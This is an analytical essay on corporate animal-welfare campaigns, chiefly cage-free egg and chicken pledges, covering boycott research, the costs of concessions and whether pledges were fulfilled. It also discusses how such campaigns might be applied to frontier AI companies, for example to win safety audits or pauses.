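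American food companies made their first cage-free pledges in 2005, a decade before Sodexo, but the share of cage-free hens rose only modestly for years. In November 2008, about 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 2, which required that hens have room to turn around and spread their wings. The state legislature later extended the standard to eggs from other states. Both laws took effect in 2015, and together they affected egg producers across the country. Advocates were pressing McDonald's more than six years after the Proposition 2 vote, so every large egg buyer had had time to notice the result in the country's most populous state.

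Bollard's estimates give a rough idea of how much this groundwork cost. His figure falls from 250 hens spared per dollar to 38 when he includes the ballot campaign and the undercover investigations. If the number of hens is the same in both estimates, the corporate campaigns made up only about 15% of the total cost. At that ratio, a $1 million corporate campaign would rely on about $5.6 million of other work, which someone would have to pay for or already have paid for.

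However, little of this groundwork resembled Webb's quiet persuasion, since ballot campaigns and releases of undercover footage are public fights. The most Fabian episode was the 2012 compromise on larger "enriched" cages, which the Humane Society of the United States accepted because it had lost hope of a cage-free industry. According to Bollard and Buckland, the pork industry sank the bill because it feared any federal law on farm-animal welfare. Pork producers had no such power over which eggs McDonald's bought.

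A law can entrench a weak standard as well as a strong one, so the bill's defeat may have been good for hens. If it had passed, producers would have spent heavily on enriched cages and then had strong reason to resist switching to cage-free barns.

### When a concession heads off a law

Campaigners may also do harm if a company's voluntary promise persuades the government not to regulate. The economists Georgy Egorov and Bard Harstad modelled this possibility in the paper "Private Politics and Public Regulation", and explained it for general readers in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018). In their model, a firm can permanently change its conduct at any moment, a regulator can impose a rule, and an activist can start a costly boycott and call it off later.

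Suppose first that no regulator is likely to act. The firm compares the cost of changing with the sales it will lose if it doesn't, so a boycott makes it more likely to change. In this case, the firm's ability to regulate itself helps the activist and hurts the firm, because activists would have no reason to boycott a firm that could not concede.

An active regulator gives the firm a new reason to change voluntarily, which is to avoid a rule it would like even less. But the firm would still rather delay. The regulator would also prefer a voluntary change, which would save the expense of making and enforcing a rule. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other.

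In a hypothetical case, the change costs the firm $1 million a month, and an official rule would cost it $5 million more in total than its own version. The firm then gains by waiting another month whenever the chance of a rule arriving in that month is below 20%. The regulator holds off because the firm might give in next month. The public saves some administrative cost but waits longer for any change. Here the option of self-regulation helps the firm and hurts the activist, who might otherwise have had a law by now.

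The prospect of a voluntary deal delays the law, not the boycott itself. When a regulator is present, the model predicts that a boycott makes public regulation more likely. For campaigners, this suggests pressing for a corporate promise when officials don't intend to act, and being much more suspicious of one when a serious bill is already under consideration.

Egorov and Harstad illustrate the difference with two boycotts. In 1995 Shell planned to sink an old oil-storage tank, the Brent Spar, in the Atlantic. Governments supported the plan, so Greenpeace had no hope of a rule against it and turned to consumers. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point, and the boycott succeeded. Various groups boycotted Nestlé for more than a decade over its marketing of infant formula and achieved little until regulators in many places stepped in.

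In Egorov and Harstad's model, boycotts work less well against a few dominant firms than against firms in a competitive industry. When competition is strong, customers can easily switch to a similar product and the firm's margins are thin, so a boycott is easy for the activist and costs the firm a lot. When competition is weak, a boycott is harder for the activist and hurts the firm less, and Egorov and Harstad expect the regulator to settle the issue. With fewer firms, a campaigner has fewer decisions to change, but each firm may be harder to hurt.

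Still, an industry with few firms can be highly competitive in Egorov and Harstad's sense. Their own example is oil, in which a few giants sell nearly identical petrol. Frontier AI may be similar, since a customer who is angry with one chatbot can open another in a minute. The evidence so far is also thin. Apart from the two boycotts, they mainly offer broad comparisons, such as the rarity of airline boycotts in the United States, where four carriers dominate. And their model describes consumer boycotts, whereas many egg campaigns won before any shopper had changed supermarkets.

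### Promises that make a law easier

Cage bans spread faster in the United States after companies made cage-free pledges in 2015 and 2016, which suggests that corporate concessions don't generally head off legislation. In November 2016, 77.64% of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on eggs from caged hens, and in 2018 Californians voted to end their production and sale by 2022. Oregon and Washington followed with bans due in 2024, according to Truthout's *Corporate "Cage-Free" Commitments Are Only Meaningful With Accountability*. This sequence doesn't prove that the pledges helped, because Californians had voted heavily for Proposition 2 before most of the pledges existed.

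But there is good reason to expect them to help. A company that has promised to buy cage-free eggs already expects to bear the cost, and a law makes its competitors bear it too. An egg producer that has built new barns has an even stronger interest in a ban on caged eggs. In 2024 Bollard asked the makers of hen housing at a large trade show in Atlanta about their sales, and almost all said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe, so the egg industry there has less to lose from a ban.

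Something similar may have happened with tuna. According to a case study that Mendez and Peacock summarise, boycotts and environmental campaigns led companies to promise "dolphin-safe" tuna, and these promises may then have led to American and international rules that reduced the number of dolphins harmed. Mendez and Peacock leave open whether egg pledges and egg laws strengthen or weaken each other, and recommend more research.

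Laws are not permanent either. Arizona's governor has delayed the state's cage ban by seven years, and the US agriculture secretary has pressed Congress to override every state ban on selling caged eggs. But laws are harder to weaken than corporate pledges, because officials have to act in public against opponents who can vote or sue, whereas a company can drop a pledge by deleting a sentence from its website.

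Law may not be slower than corporate pledges, if both are timed from the vote or pledge. Proposition 2 took just over six years from the ballot to enforcement, slightly less than leading American restaurants and convenience stores took on average to fulfil their cage-free pledges. California's 2018 ban allowed a little over three years. These figures exclude the years of work before each vote and the campaigns that won the pledges.

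## When a company gives in, and why AI firms might not

Tyler Johnston had recently left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore similar work on AI when he replied to Harris's 2023 proposal. He agreed that AI safety lacked such campaigns, but he had a persistent worry. In his experience, a food company decided whether to give in by making a fairly simple comparison:

give in if expected cost of holding out ≥ expected cost of giving in

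The first of these is the campaign cost and the second is the concession cost. Johnston admitted that comparing the two was an oversimplification, and that he was speculating from experience, not statistics. Executives sometimes change a policy because they think the change is right. Still, he thought the comparison explained the vast majority of the difference between companies that gave in and those that didn't. An egg buyer could easily estimate its concession cost, which was small, but Johnston feared that an AI firm's might have no upper limit.

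Scholars reached much the same comparison by starting from a different question. King (2016), in *Reputation, risk, and anti-corporate activism*, asks why executives ever concede to activists who have less power than they do, no formal say in the company and an agenda that most managers probably consider marginal. Joseph Luders, who studied the American civil rights movement, looked for the answer in two kinds of cost to the target: disruption costs, which the movement causes, and concession costs, which the target expects to bear if it agrees. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses he predicted.

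| | Conceding is cheap | Conceding is costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Little disruption** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds firm |
| **Heavy disruption** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The companies that pledged to go cage-free look like accommodators. If Johnston is right about AI firms, they belong in the right-hand column, where even a powerful campaign may win only token concessions.

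Luders thought that targets weigh the costs of conceding and resisting, whatever they believe. Sidney Smyer, a real-estate tycoon in Birmingham, Alabama, is an example. During the 1963 boycott he led the local elite's push for integration while insisting "I'm still a segregationist", according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*. Luders's model also predicts that William Craig, Northern Ireland's home affairs minister in 1968, would vacillate, because he faced high costs whether he conceded or held out. Instead, Craig resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post and went on opposing the civil rights movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model needs to include emotional and ideological costs. An AI executive who feels a duty to build the technology first might behave like Craig, while one who privately fears it might concede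 more readily than the financial comparison predicts.

### Pricing a concession

A company that holds out may lose sales, damage its reputation, lose staff and attract regulators. These are expected costs, so a 10% chance of losing $50 million counts as $5 million. A bad reputation hurts a company largely through later sales, hiring and regulation, so adding up all four costs at full value counts some of the damage twice.

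The size of these costs depends on what the company sells. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) advises activists to pick companies whose customers are ordinary consumers and can easily switch brands. Petrol stations are much more vulnerable than makers of machine tools. An AI firm with a famous chatbot is less vulnerable than it looks if most of its revenue comes from business customers.

The yearly cost of conceding has three parts:

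(extra cost per unit × units per year) − extra revenue from higher prices + expected cost of further demands

When McDonald's made its cage-free pledge in 2015, it was buying about two billion eggs a year, or 167 million dozen, for its American restaurants. Bollard and Buckland put the extra cost of producing cage-free eggs at 19 cents a dozen, so the change would cost about $32 million a year. If restaurants charged one cent more per egg, they would recover $20 million of that, leaving $12 million.

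Even the full $32 million is about 0.4% of the $8.2 billion profit that McDonald's made in 2024. Franchisees run most of the restaurants and pay for the eggs, so the company itself would bear little of the cost directly. The weak point in this calculation is the 19 cents per dozen, a recent estimate of producers' extra cost. Suppliers may have charged McDonald's more, especially when cage-free eggs were scarce. At a full dollar extra per dozen, the bill would be $167 million, or 2% of profit, which a large company can still plan for. Johnston similarly argued that food companies in general could start buying cage-free eggs within weeks or months, and would pay perhaps 10% to 20% more for a single ingredient.

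The risk that a concession will invite further demands is harder to estimate. In 1997 the oil company BP broke with its industry by calling for action on climate change, and then set a target of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10%. A Greenpeace official called it one of "the good guys in this industry". When BP later sought permission to drill in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, activists used its green image against it. Their shareholder resolution to phase out oil and gas production won only 7% of the vote but drew a lot of publicity. In 2002 BP left the group that was lobbying to open the refuge. Executives who remember this may reasonably wonder whether a first concession will stop the demands.

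### Which boycotts win

The best-known evidence on the campaign side comes from Brayden King of Northwestern University. His *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examines why some boycott targets concede and others don't. The sample covered large, publicly traded corporations that faced boycotts reported in five national American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 firms, 53 (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

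Firms were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect on firms whose reputations had recently declined. A previous fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that executives probably fear a boycott's effect on the company's reputation more than its effect on revenue.

In a second analysis, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) distinguished two ways of hurting a company. "Market disruption" damages its ability to earn and use money, which King measured by the fall in its share price. "Mediated disruption" damages its image through third parties, which he measured by national press coverage. Formal organisation, public demonstrations and celebrity supporters all brought more coverage, but none affected the initial fall in the share price. Larger firms were more exposed to both kinds of disruption,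 while firms with spare resources were better at avoiding a fall in their share price.

Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes an analysis of 133 boycotts of 177 firms. Share prices fell by half a percent on average after a boycott announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if it continued. About 25% of the boycotts won a concession, a lower rate than in the 2008 sample, which counted a different set of firms.

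Firms that ranked highly on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies got 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. King advised such firms to concede early. This seems to conflict with his earlier finding that firms with strong reputations are more likely to refuse to concede. The advice and the finding are compatible if a strong reputation protects a company at first but gives it more to lose once coverage builds up.

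These figures don't fit directly into Johnston's comparison, because investors who expect a company to concede will mark down its shares by the cost of conceding. The fall then mixes the two costs that Johnston wanted to compare. For a company worth $100 billion, a half-percent fall is $500 million. An egg bill of $32 million a year forever is worth about $400 million today to investors who want an 8% return. The announcement alone would therefore seem to justify giving in, but part of the $500 million may be the expected cost of the eggs. The shares may also recover. Baron considered the earlier research on boycotts and share prices largely inconclusive. Several studies found losses, but one found that the value of 54 targets had risen.

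King's success rates probably overstate how often campaigns succeed, because the sample included only boycotts that had reached a national newspaper. Baron suspected that a full record of attempts would show that most boycotts fail. But he also compared a boycott to a presidential veto, because companies change policies in advance to avoid a campaign, just as Congress changes bills to avoid a veto. A count of public fights misses these early changes. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) also studies how firms can make themselves less likely targets.

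Jesse Jackson's 1982 boycott of the brewer Anheuser-Busch failed against an apparently ideal target. Black customers drank 15% of the company's beer and could easily have switched brands. Jackson wanted 15% of its bank deposits and purchases to go to Black-owned businesses, and 15% of its wholesalers to be Black. But minorities made up 18% of the company's staff, and it was on good terms with Black leaders in its home city, St. Louis. One of its two Black board members followed Jackson from city to city, holding press conferences about the company's record. A year later Jackson met the chairman and backed down. AI firms with a relatively good reputation for safety could try the same defence.

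By 2017 King had begun to doubt that conceding was still the best response. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* he suggested that so many groups were now calling boycotts that none could hold attention for long, and that companies might do better to "wait it out". Frontier AI firms are constantly in the news, which makes them easy to write about, but any one criticism soon has to compete for attention.

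### What concentration changes

In an industry of three firms, campaigners need to persuade only three companies, and can monitor them much more easily than they could monitor 300. They can also make the firms compete. If a group announces that it will campaign only against the worst firm, each has a reason to do slightly better than its rivals, and the whole industry may improve even if only one firm, or none, faces a campaign.

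Campaigners have fewer firms to persuade in a concentrated industry, but that doesn't make any one firm easier to persuade. Suppose each firm has an even chance of conceding, whatever the others do. Campaigners can then expect to win half the market on average, whether it has three equal firms or 300. With three firms, they have a one-in-eight chance of winning the whole market and the same chance of winning none of it, while with 300 either result is practically impossible. Concentration makes campaigns cheaper to run and their results more extreme. It raises the average share won only if one firm's concession makes the next more likely, as happened after McDonald's conceded.

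Large firms can also hold out for longer. In *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023), marketing professor Yakov Bart says boycotts are often less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power. Egorov and Harstad's model predicts the same. But firms whose customers can switch easily face a different problem, because the first to accept a higher cost may lose business to its rivals until they do the same.

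In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews surrounded the dolphins with nets to catch the tuna, killing large numbers of them. Environmental groups, led by the Earth Island Institute, called for a boycott of canned tuna in 1988 and released undercover video from a Panamanian boat. On 12 April 1990 Heinz, which owned the StarKist brand, announced it would stop buying tuna caught this way. The companies behind Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea made similar promises the same day. Together the three sold most of the canned tuna in the United States.

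An industry of 300 canners probably couldn't have done this in an afternoon. Dolphin deaths from fishing in the eastern Pacific fell from nearly 100,000 in 1989 to fewer than 4,000 in 1993, although a 1992 international agreement that limited these deaths deserves part of the credit.

But the canners, like McDonald's, were buyers. They could get tuna from the western Pacific, where crews rarely set nets around dolphins. Much of the cost fell on American boats in the eastern Pacific, and campaigners didn't need the boat owners' consent. The tuna campaign is therefore good evidence that pressing a few dominant buyers works, but much weaker evidence that pressing a few dominant producers does. A frontier AI firm produces what it sells, so it has no one else to pass the cost to.

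### The cost of falling behind

Johnston used Google to illustrate what an AI firm might lose. Google had more than 90% of the web search market, yet by his account it went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, a much smaller search engine. If a company that dominant could panic over a competitor's chatbot, a firm in a close race would presumably be very reluctant to accept any safeguard that slowed it down. Johnston reasoned that if leading in AI is worth as much as the companies believe, campaigners would have to threaten a "ridiculous amount of financial risk" to win meaningful safeguards.

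He was right that the stakes are much higher than with eggs, but they do have an upper limit, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The cost of a demand also depends on how much it reduces the firm's chance of winning. Suppose the leading position is worth $1 trillion. A safety test that delays each model by a week and lowers the firm's chance of leading by a tenth of a percentage point costs it $1 billion. A six-month pause that lowers the chance by 20 points costs $200 billion. Most campaigns could never threaten a loss that large. The test is a more realistic demand, though it still costs as much as 30 years of cage-free eggs for McDonald's.

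Harris answered that the race could help campaigners. If falling a few months behind hurts a firm so much, a campaign that threatens to cause such a delay has a lot of power over it. Harris also thought that campaigners could sometimes disrupt a business without changing its policy, as opponents of the death penalty had done with lethal injection drugs. A campaign that forced a pause in one part of frontier development might be valuable even if the firm never agreed to anything.

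Johnston found this persuasive, and a few weeks later said he was much less certain of his objection. But his original worry still applies to most ordinary tactics, such as petitions and embarrassing advertisements, because they don't delay training runs. Resignations by researchers might, as might a court order that stops work on a data centre. Harris's reply therefore helps campaigners who can delay a firm's work much more than those who can only damage its reputation.

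### Asks that a firm can afford

Campaigners can also choose demands that barely affect the race. A firm that publishes its safety test results or protects staff who report dangers gives up some secrecy and management time, but probably very little of its lead. Johnston argued that if a worthwhile safeguard is easy to adopt, friendly persuasion ought to be enough to get it. That may be too optimistic, since companies neglect plenty of easy improvements until someone pressures them. Still, the argument suggests that pressure is most useful for moderately burdensome demands, which a firm would refuse in a friendly meeting but would accept to end a campaign.

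An expensive demand becomes cheaper for each firm if its rivals accept it at the same time. Almost all of the $200 billion cost in the six-month pause example comes from losing ground to competitors. If every serious competitor paused too, each firm would mainly lose six months of revenue from new models. A campaign could ask each firm to promise to pause once named rivals do. Such a promise is easy to make because it costs nothing until the last rival joins, but it may never take effect, because the last firm to join gains the most by staying out. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The tuna canners needed no formal agreement, but each could see that matching Heinz would cost it little.

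A campaign also needs a specific demand. Johnston found that food companies would readily say they were committed to animal welfare and would "strive" to improve it, but were much more reluctant to adopt a named cage-free standard, because others could then hold them to it. The details of AI audits were still unsettled in 2023, so he feared that a campaign for "external audits" would win only a vague promise. He thought the commitments AI companies had recently made with the White House were similarly vague.

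Harris thought campaigners should watch for this danger but not expect less from campaigns because of it, and suggested using existing evaluators such as Apollo Research. Johnston doubted that a firm would commit permanently to one evaluator. He thought campaigners should be wary of such a commitment too, because the evaluator could later lower its standards. He preferred an independent body to approve evaluators' tests.

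The campaigns for meat chickens offer a precedent for asking companies to commit to an unfinished standard. Campaigners wanted slower-growing breeds but didn't yet know which were best, so they got companies to promise that by 2024 they would use breeds approved by a certifier, Global Animal Partnership, which was still waiting for research from the University of Guelph. Relying on a certifier makes it possible to check a promise even before anyone has worked out the details. But the company agrees to a cost it can't yet calculate, and an AI firm that fears falling behind may find that harder to accept than a demanding standard it can read in advance.

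### Looking better and being better

In 1995, facing a boycott, Shell gave up its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil-storage tank, but this may not have helped the environment. Greenpeace had estimated that the tank held 5,000 tons of sludge, while Shell had put it at about 100. Greenpeace's British director later apologised for the error. An article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the tank would probably have done minimal harm, and some scientists thought disposal on land carried more serious risks. Shell stuck to its new decision anyway, as Baron recounts, since the boycott had made the original plan expensive to defend.

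In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston warned of a similar problem in AI, arguing that campaigners can easily reward companies for looking better instead of being better. His example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies, in which AI firms set out the safeguards they intend to adopt as their models become more capable. The campaign ran advertisements quoting AI leaders admitting that the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston wanted those leaders to speak openly and thought that even an inadequate safety policy was worth having. If campaigners used executives' candour against them, executives would learn to keep quiet. If they attacked weak policies, a firm that published one would get more criticism than a firm that published nothing.

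One reader replied that the public had a right to know what AI leaders believed, and would reasonably ask why they were building something they considered so dangerous. Johnston agreed that people should know, but objected to using the quotations to punish a particular firm for its safety policy. He compared campaigning to a repeated game in which campaigners should cooperate when a company does what they want and retaliate only when it doesn't. The reader pointed out that the campaign believed the leading firms were already behaving badly by building ever more powerful models. Campaigners who hold that view have little reason to reward a firm for a safety document.

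Another reader suggested increasing both rewards and punishments, with one group praising a firm while another attacked it. The reader also thought there was almost no chance that AI leaders would fall silent and let others control the debate. Johnston welcomed a movement with different roles but objected to attacks on the improvement itself. When he campaigned for cage-free eggs, some activists called the reform a scam. In his experience this only spread the belief that the reform was meaningless, though he cited evidence that it nearly halved the time hens spent suffering. The reader withdrew the original comment.

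Food campaigners usually praised a company for taking a step, even if they considered it inadequate. Mercy For Animals publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for its promise on chicken welfare, although Johnston noted that Popeyes probably still had animal abuse in its supply chain. The praise showed other companies that moving ahead of their competitors would bring some relief from pressure.

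Some evidence suggests that modest first steps can lead to larger reforms. King and his co-authors followed 300 large corporations, and Kellogg Insight reports that the ones activists targeted most often were the most likely to make initial responses that led to farther-reaching reforms over time. Activists may have targeted the companies they thought most likely to change, so the pattern doesn't prove that pressure caused the later reforms. Still, it gives campaigners a reason to accept a modest first step from an AI firm, provided they keep pressing for more.

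## Whether food companies kept their egg and chicken promises

By July 2025, food companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2024, but by February 2026 they had fulfilled only 64% of those due by the end of 2025. The rate fell because more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the world total, came due in 2025, and most of the companies that had made them missed the deadline.

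In *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, Sarfas (2025) announced the 92% figure on behalf of the Open Wing Alliance and considered it a good sign for upcoming deadlines. In March 2026, Faunalytics published the 64% figure from Chicken Watch, a website where advocacy groups log companies' pledges.

| Pledges due by the end of | Date of count | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | April 2024 | 89% |
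| 2024 | July 2025 | 92% |
| 2024 | February 2026 | 93% |
| 2025 | February 2026 | 64% |

Neither Sarfas nor Faunalytics gives a separate rate for pledges due in 2025, but their counts allow a rough calculation. If the 1,000 pledges due in 2025 are 40% of the total, the total is about 2,500, so at most 1,500 were due by the end of 2024. If all 1,500 were, companies had fulfilled 1,600 pledges overall (64% of 2,500), including 1,395 of the older ones (93% of 1,500). That leaves 205 of the 1,000 due in 2025, or about 20%. If only 1,000 were due by the end of 2024, because more companies had picked dates after 2025, the same calculation gives 35%. These estimates suggest that companies had fulfilled roughly 20% to 35% of their 2025 pledges by February.

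The estimate may be a little low, because a pledge counts as fulfilled only once it is publicly confirmed, and the February count came barely a month after the last 2025 deadlines. Companies had four months before the 2024 count and seven before the 2025 count. When a reader raised this mismatch, Carley Betts of the Open Wing Alliance replied that other work had delayed the 2025 count and that the rate would have risen even on April's figures. Late announcements will presumably raise the 2025 group's rate too, but 200 more would lift it only to somewhere between 40% and 55%.

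In October 2025, The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025) gave a more positive result: a majority of global companies had reached their 2025 goals. The ranking covered only companies with worldwide pledges, so it left out the many that had promised to change in one country or region.

### Counting hens instead of companies

Viking Cruises was 99% cage-free a year after it published its pledge, and finished soon afterwards. In a count of companies, that success counts as much as a failure by Walmart. Another reader told Betts that 92% would overstate progress if the companies that use the most eggs were falling behind. Suppose nine companies each use the eggs of a million hens and a tenth uses the eggs of 20 million. If the nine keep their promises and the tenth does not, the fulfilment rate is 90%, but only 31% of the hens have left their cages.

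Something like this has happened in the United States. In June 2025 Bollard and Buckland looked at seven large companies that were behind schedule or had gone quiet: Walmart, Kroger, Target, Albertsons, Subway, Marriott and Best Western. Each appeared to be at least 25% cage-free, and together they had spared more than 30 million hens from cages. If all seven were at exactly 25%, they would be using about 120 million hens, 90 million of them in cages.

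That is roughly the size of the whole American shortfall. One researcher estimated that 75% of the country's hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet their pledges, and Faunalytics gives the actual share as 46%. In a flock of about 300 million, that 29-point gap is 87 million hens. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the 90 million is an upper estimate and some of those hens live abroad. Still, a handful of buyers could account for most of the shortfall while barely changing the percentage of companies that kept their pledges.

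Sources disagree about what share of American hens were cage-free a decade ago. Bollard and Buckland, using Department of Agriculture data, say the share rose from about 13% to 45% in the decade to May 2025. Faunalytics puts the 2015 share at 6%. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide*, a news summary from May 2026 and a weaker source, gives 10% a decade ago and 48% now. Some of the difference may come from whether the count includes organic hens, which also live without cages. The 13% is the best baseline because it comes from the same government data as the 45%. The choice of baseline has little effect on measured progress, since on any of these figures the flock has gone 52% to 58% of the way from its starting share to 75%.

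This is a big change in ten years, but it falls far short of what companies promised. At the average pace so far, a little over three percentage points a year, the flock would be 75% cage-free in 2034 or 2035. Producers told the Humane League that they expect more than half of American hens to be cage-free by 2027.

### Who finished and who backed away

McDonald's, whose 2015 pledge set off the American wave, kept its promise, as did Starbucks, Amazon and Costco. Costco's case suggests that a company that gives in reluctantly can still deliver quickly. It had refused to set a date until campaigners released footage from one of its suppliers, but by September 2018 cage-free eggs made up 89% of the shell eggs it sold in the United States, according to Rethink Priorities.

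Walmart was the first of the giant retailers to back away from its promise, saying that its customers and suppliers "have not kept pace with our aspiration". Kroger followed. Target waited until bird flu had driven up egg prices and then cited the cost to families. Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch company that owns several American supermarket chains, moved its deadline from 2025 to 2032.

Dropping caged eggs is harder for supermarkets than for restaurants in one respect, because a supermarket has to take its cheapest carton off the shelf, while customers at McDonald's never choose between two kinds of egg. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Costco, Trader Joe's and Whole Foods are retailers too. Seven of Britain's ten largest supermarket chains had also stopped selling caged eggs by mid-2025, as had almost all the major German ones.

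Advocates answered the American delays with new campaigns. Faunalytics counts the campaign against Ahold Delhaize as a success because the company recommitted to going cage-free by 2032. But according to Bollard and Buckland, the company had already chosen that date in December 2024, when it postponed its original deadline. If both accounts are right, the campaign won a firmer promise but not an earlier date, and hens will wait seven years longer than the company first promised.

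Annual rankings are the other main tool. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) now has three parts, covering food-service companies, food manufacturers and restaurants. The League says the worst performers report nothing and some have deleted their policies. None of the parts covers grocers, although retailers buy most of the eggs covered by the American pledges. Manufacturers have done better. In mid-2025 the five largest American makers of packaged food were on course to meet their pledges by the end of the year, and Conagra had met its pledge a year early.

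### Demand, price and supply

Kroger said it missed its target because customers had been slow to buy cage-free eggs. Surveys suggest this is partly true. In an American study that Faunalytics summarises, 55% of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs, while the rest would pay at least $2.51 more per dozen. A shop that stocks both kinds will keep selling caged eggs to the 55%. But Kroger had promised to stop selling caged eggs, and it could do that without waiting for customers' preferences to change. Bollard and Buckland add that supermarkets don't label caged eggs as caged, so shoppers who buy the cheapest carton may not know the eggs came from caged hens.

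A supermarket that breaks a cage-free promise also has little to fear from its shoppers until campaigners tell them about it. In one survey, 56% of people who bought eggs didn't know whether their own shop had made such a promise. In another, 46% of a large American grocer's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke one.

The price argument is weaker, since Target charges no more for cage-free eggs in Michigan than for caged ones in Chicago. Bollard and Buckland found that, in most states, chains charged between $1 (Kroger) and $2.50 (Publix) extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, at least five times the extra cost of producing them. Bird flu also may not have been the only reason eggs in general became so expensive. Law360's *Egg Producers Settle Collusion Claims From DOJ, States* reports that the producers Cal-Maine, Versova and Hickman's settled claims that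 they had inflated prices by manipulating an industry benchmark. A settlement doesn't prove the claims, and the claims don't explain the gap between caged and cage-free prices.

US Foods and Chick-fil-A both blamed bird flu for their failure, but neither had made much progress before the outbreak. Since then, the supply of caged eggs has fallen more than the supply of cage-free ones. In a survey of 37 American egg producers, 49% expected no cage-free shortages in 2025 or 2026, and nearly all the rest expected only brief ones.

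That survey is weaker evidence than advocates suggest. Some of the biggest buyers had already backed away from their pledges by the time the producers answered, so ample supply may have reflected weak orders. If every company had insisted in 2025 on the cage-free eggs it had pledged to buy, the country would have needed about 87 million more cage-free hens. Industry analysts put the cost of converting to cage-free at $30 to $40 per hen, so the missing conversions would cost roughly $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion and take several years. A company that started looking for cage-free eggs in 2024 would have struggled to find enough.

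However, companies had ten years, and producers build barns when they have firm orders. A buyer that signed a long contract in 2018 would have helped create the supply it later said was missing. The shortage was therefore a poor excuse for Walmart, though a fair one for a small company with little influence over farmers.

The excuses are more understandable in developing markets, where cage-free eggs can cost 80% to 300% more than caged ones and are hardly available in some places. One response is the "impact incentive", which lets a company keep using caged eggs in one place while paying for extra cage-free production elsewhere. Compass Group, the world's largest caterer, was the first company to commit publicly to using these incentives in emerging markets. The incentives may help hens as much as buying cage-free eggs directly, but they make it less clear what a fulfilled pledge means,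 because the company may still be serving caged eggs.

### How much the pledges did by themselves

Hens could have moved out of cages for other reasons, such as new laws, so fulfilled pledges don't show how many hens moved because of the pledges. In the only statistical study to test this across many countries, Mendez and Peacock estimated that each new pledge raised a country's cage-free share by 0.035 percentage points.

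The method compares each country with itself over time. If farms move hens out of cages faster after companies in that country make more pledges, and no law or bird flu outbreak explains the difference, the model attributes it to the pledges. This removes the effect of anything fixed about a country, such as a long-standing dislike of cages. It can't fully remove the effect of changes that coincide with the pledges, such as growing public concern, which might lead companies to make pledges and farmers to stop using cages.

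Mendez and Peacock also checked whether companies were making pledges because farmers were already converting. They did this using pressure campaigns, which push companies to make pledges but rarely target farmers directly, and found no sign of reverse causation. The check depends on the assumption that campaigns affect farmers only through pledges, and campaigners may well choose countries where farming is already changing.

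The estimated effect of a cage law depends heavily on the type of model. The near-zero effect comes from the model Mendez and Peacock prefer, which keeps the cage-free share between 0 and 100%. In their simpler linear models, a law raised the share by a statistically significant 5.2 points and a pledge raised it by a non-significant 0.014 points, so one law had the effect of about 370 pledges. They give good technical reasons for their preference, but the choice of model shouldn't matter this much if the data were clear.

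The study's data also stop in 2018, before most of the deadlines, so it mainly captures early movers and would miss a late rush of conversions. It gives a small restaurant chain's pledge the same weight as Walmart's, which probably pulls the estimated effect towards zero. It has no data on the price premium for cage-free eggs, which may push the estimate up. The Humane League's research arm, the researchers' former employer, initially funded the work. The researchers published their plan in advance and released their code and most of their data, which makes bias harder to hide.

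Mendez and Peacock also cite a researcher named Sarek, who used a model to estimate that pledges raised the cage-free share of American egg production by between 2.1 and 10 percentage points from 2005 to 2018. The range is wide because Sarek had to guess what shoppers and farmers would have done without the pledges.

Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* summarises a more recent study by researchers at Michigan State University, who examined hotel chains' purchasing records and interviewed 12 people from seven hotel groups in December 2025. They concluded that hotels buy cage-free eggs mainly because of regulation, not demand from guests. Where rules are strong, as in Western Europe, the hotels that a chain manages itself can reach 80% to 90% cage-free. In most of Asia, Africa and Latin America, the share is often below half, and in some countries it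 is close to zero.

This pattern fits the argument for laws, but rich countries with strict rules also tend to have cheaper cage-free eggs and more concerned consumers. The sample was small, and a hotel industry body commissioned the work. Hotels that have broken their pledges stand to benefit from the conclusion that only governments can solve the problem.

The same researchers also found that in markets such as the United States and Britain, franchised hotels were 20 to 50 percentage points less cage-free than hotels that the same kind of company managed directly. Regulation can't explain the gap, because both operate under the same laws. The difference is who buys the eggs. A chain's headquarters can order its own kitchens to switch, while a franchise owner often chooses suppliers independently. Franchising doesn't fully excuse a broken promise, though, since McDonald's kept its promise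 and franchisees run most of its restaurants. A pledge means more if the company that signs it controls the purchasing or makes its standard binding on those who do.

### Why the chicken promises failed

Companies had fulfilled just 6% of the Better Chicken Commitments due by the end of 2025. The rate was 35% in Europe and 1% in North America. Companies had fulfilled most egg pledges with earlier deadlines, but only about 4.5% of the chicken commitments due by the end of 2024. Faunalytics also found that 76% of the companies with deadlines in 2025 or earlier had published nothing about their progress. More than 350 commitments are due in 2026.

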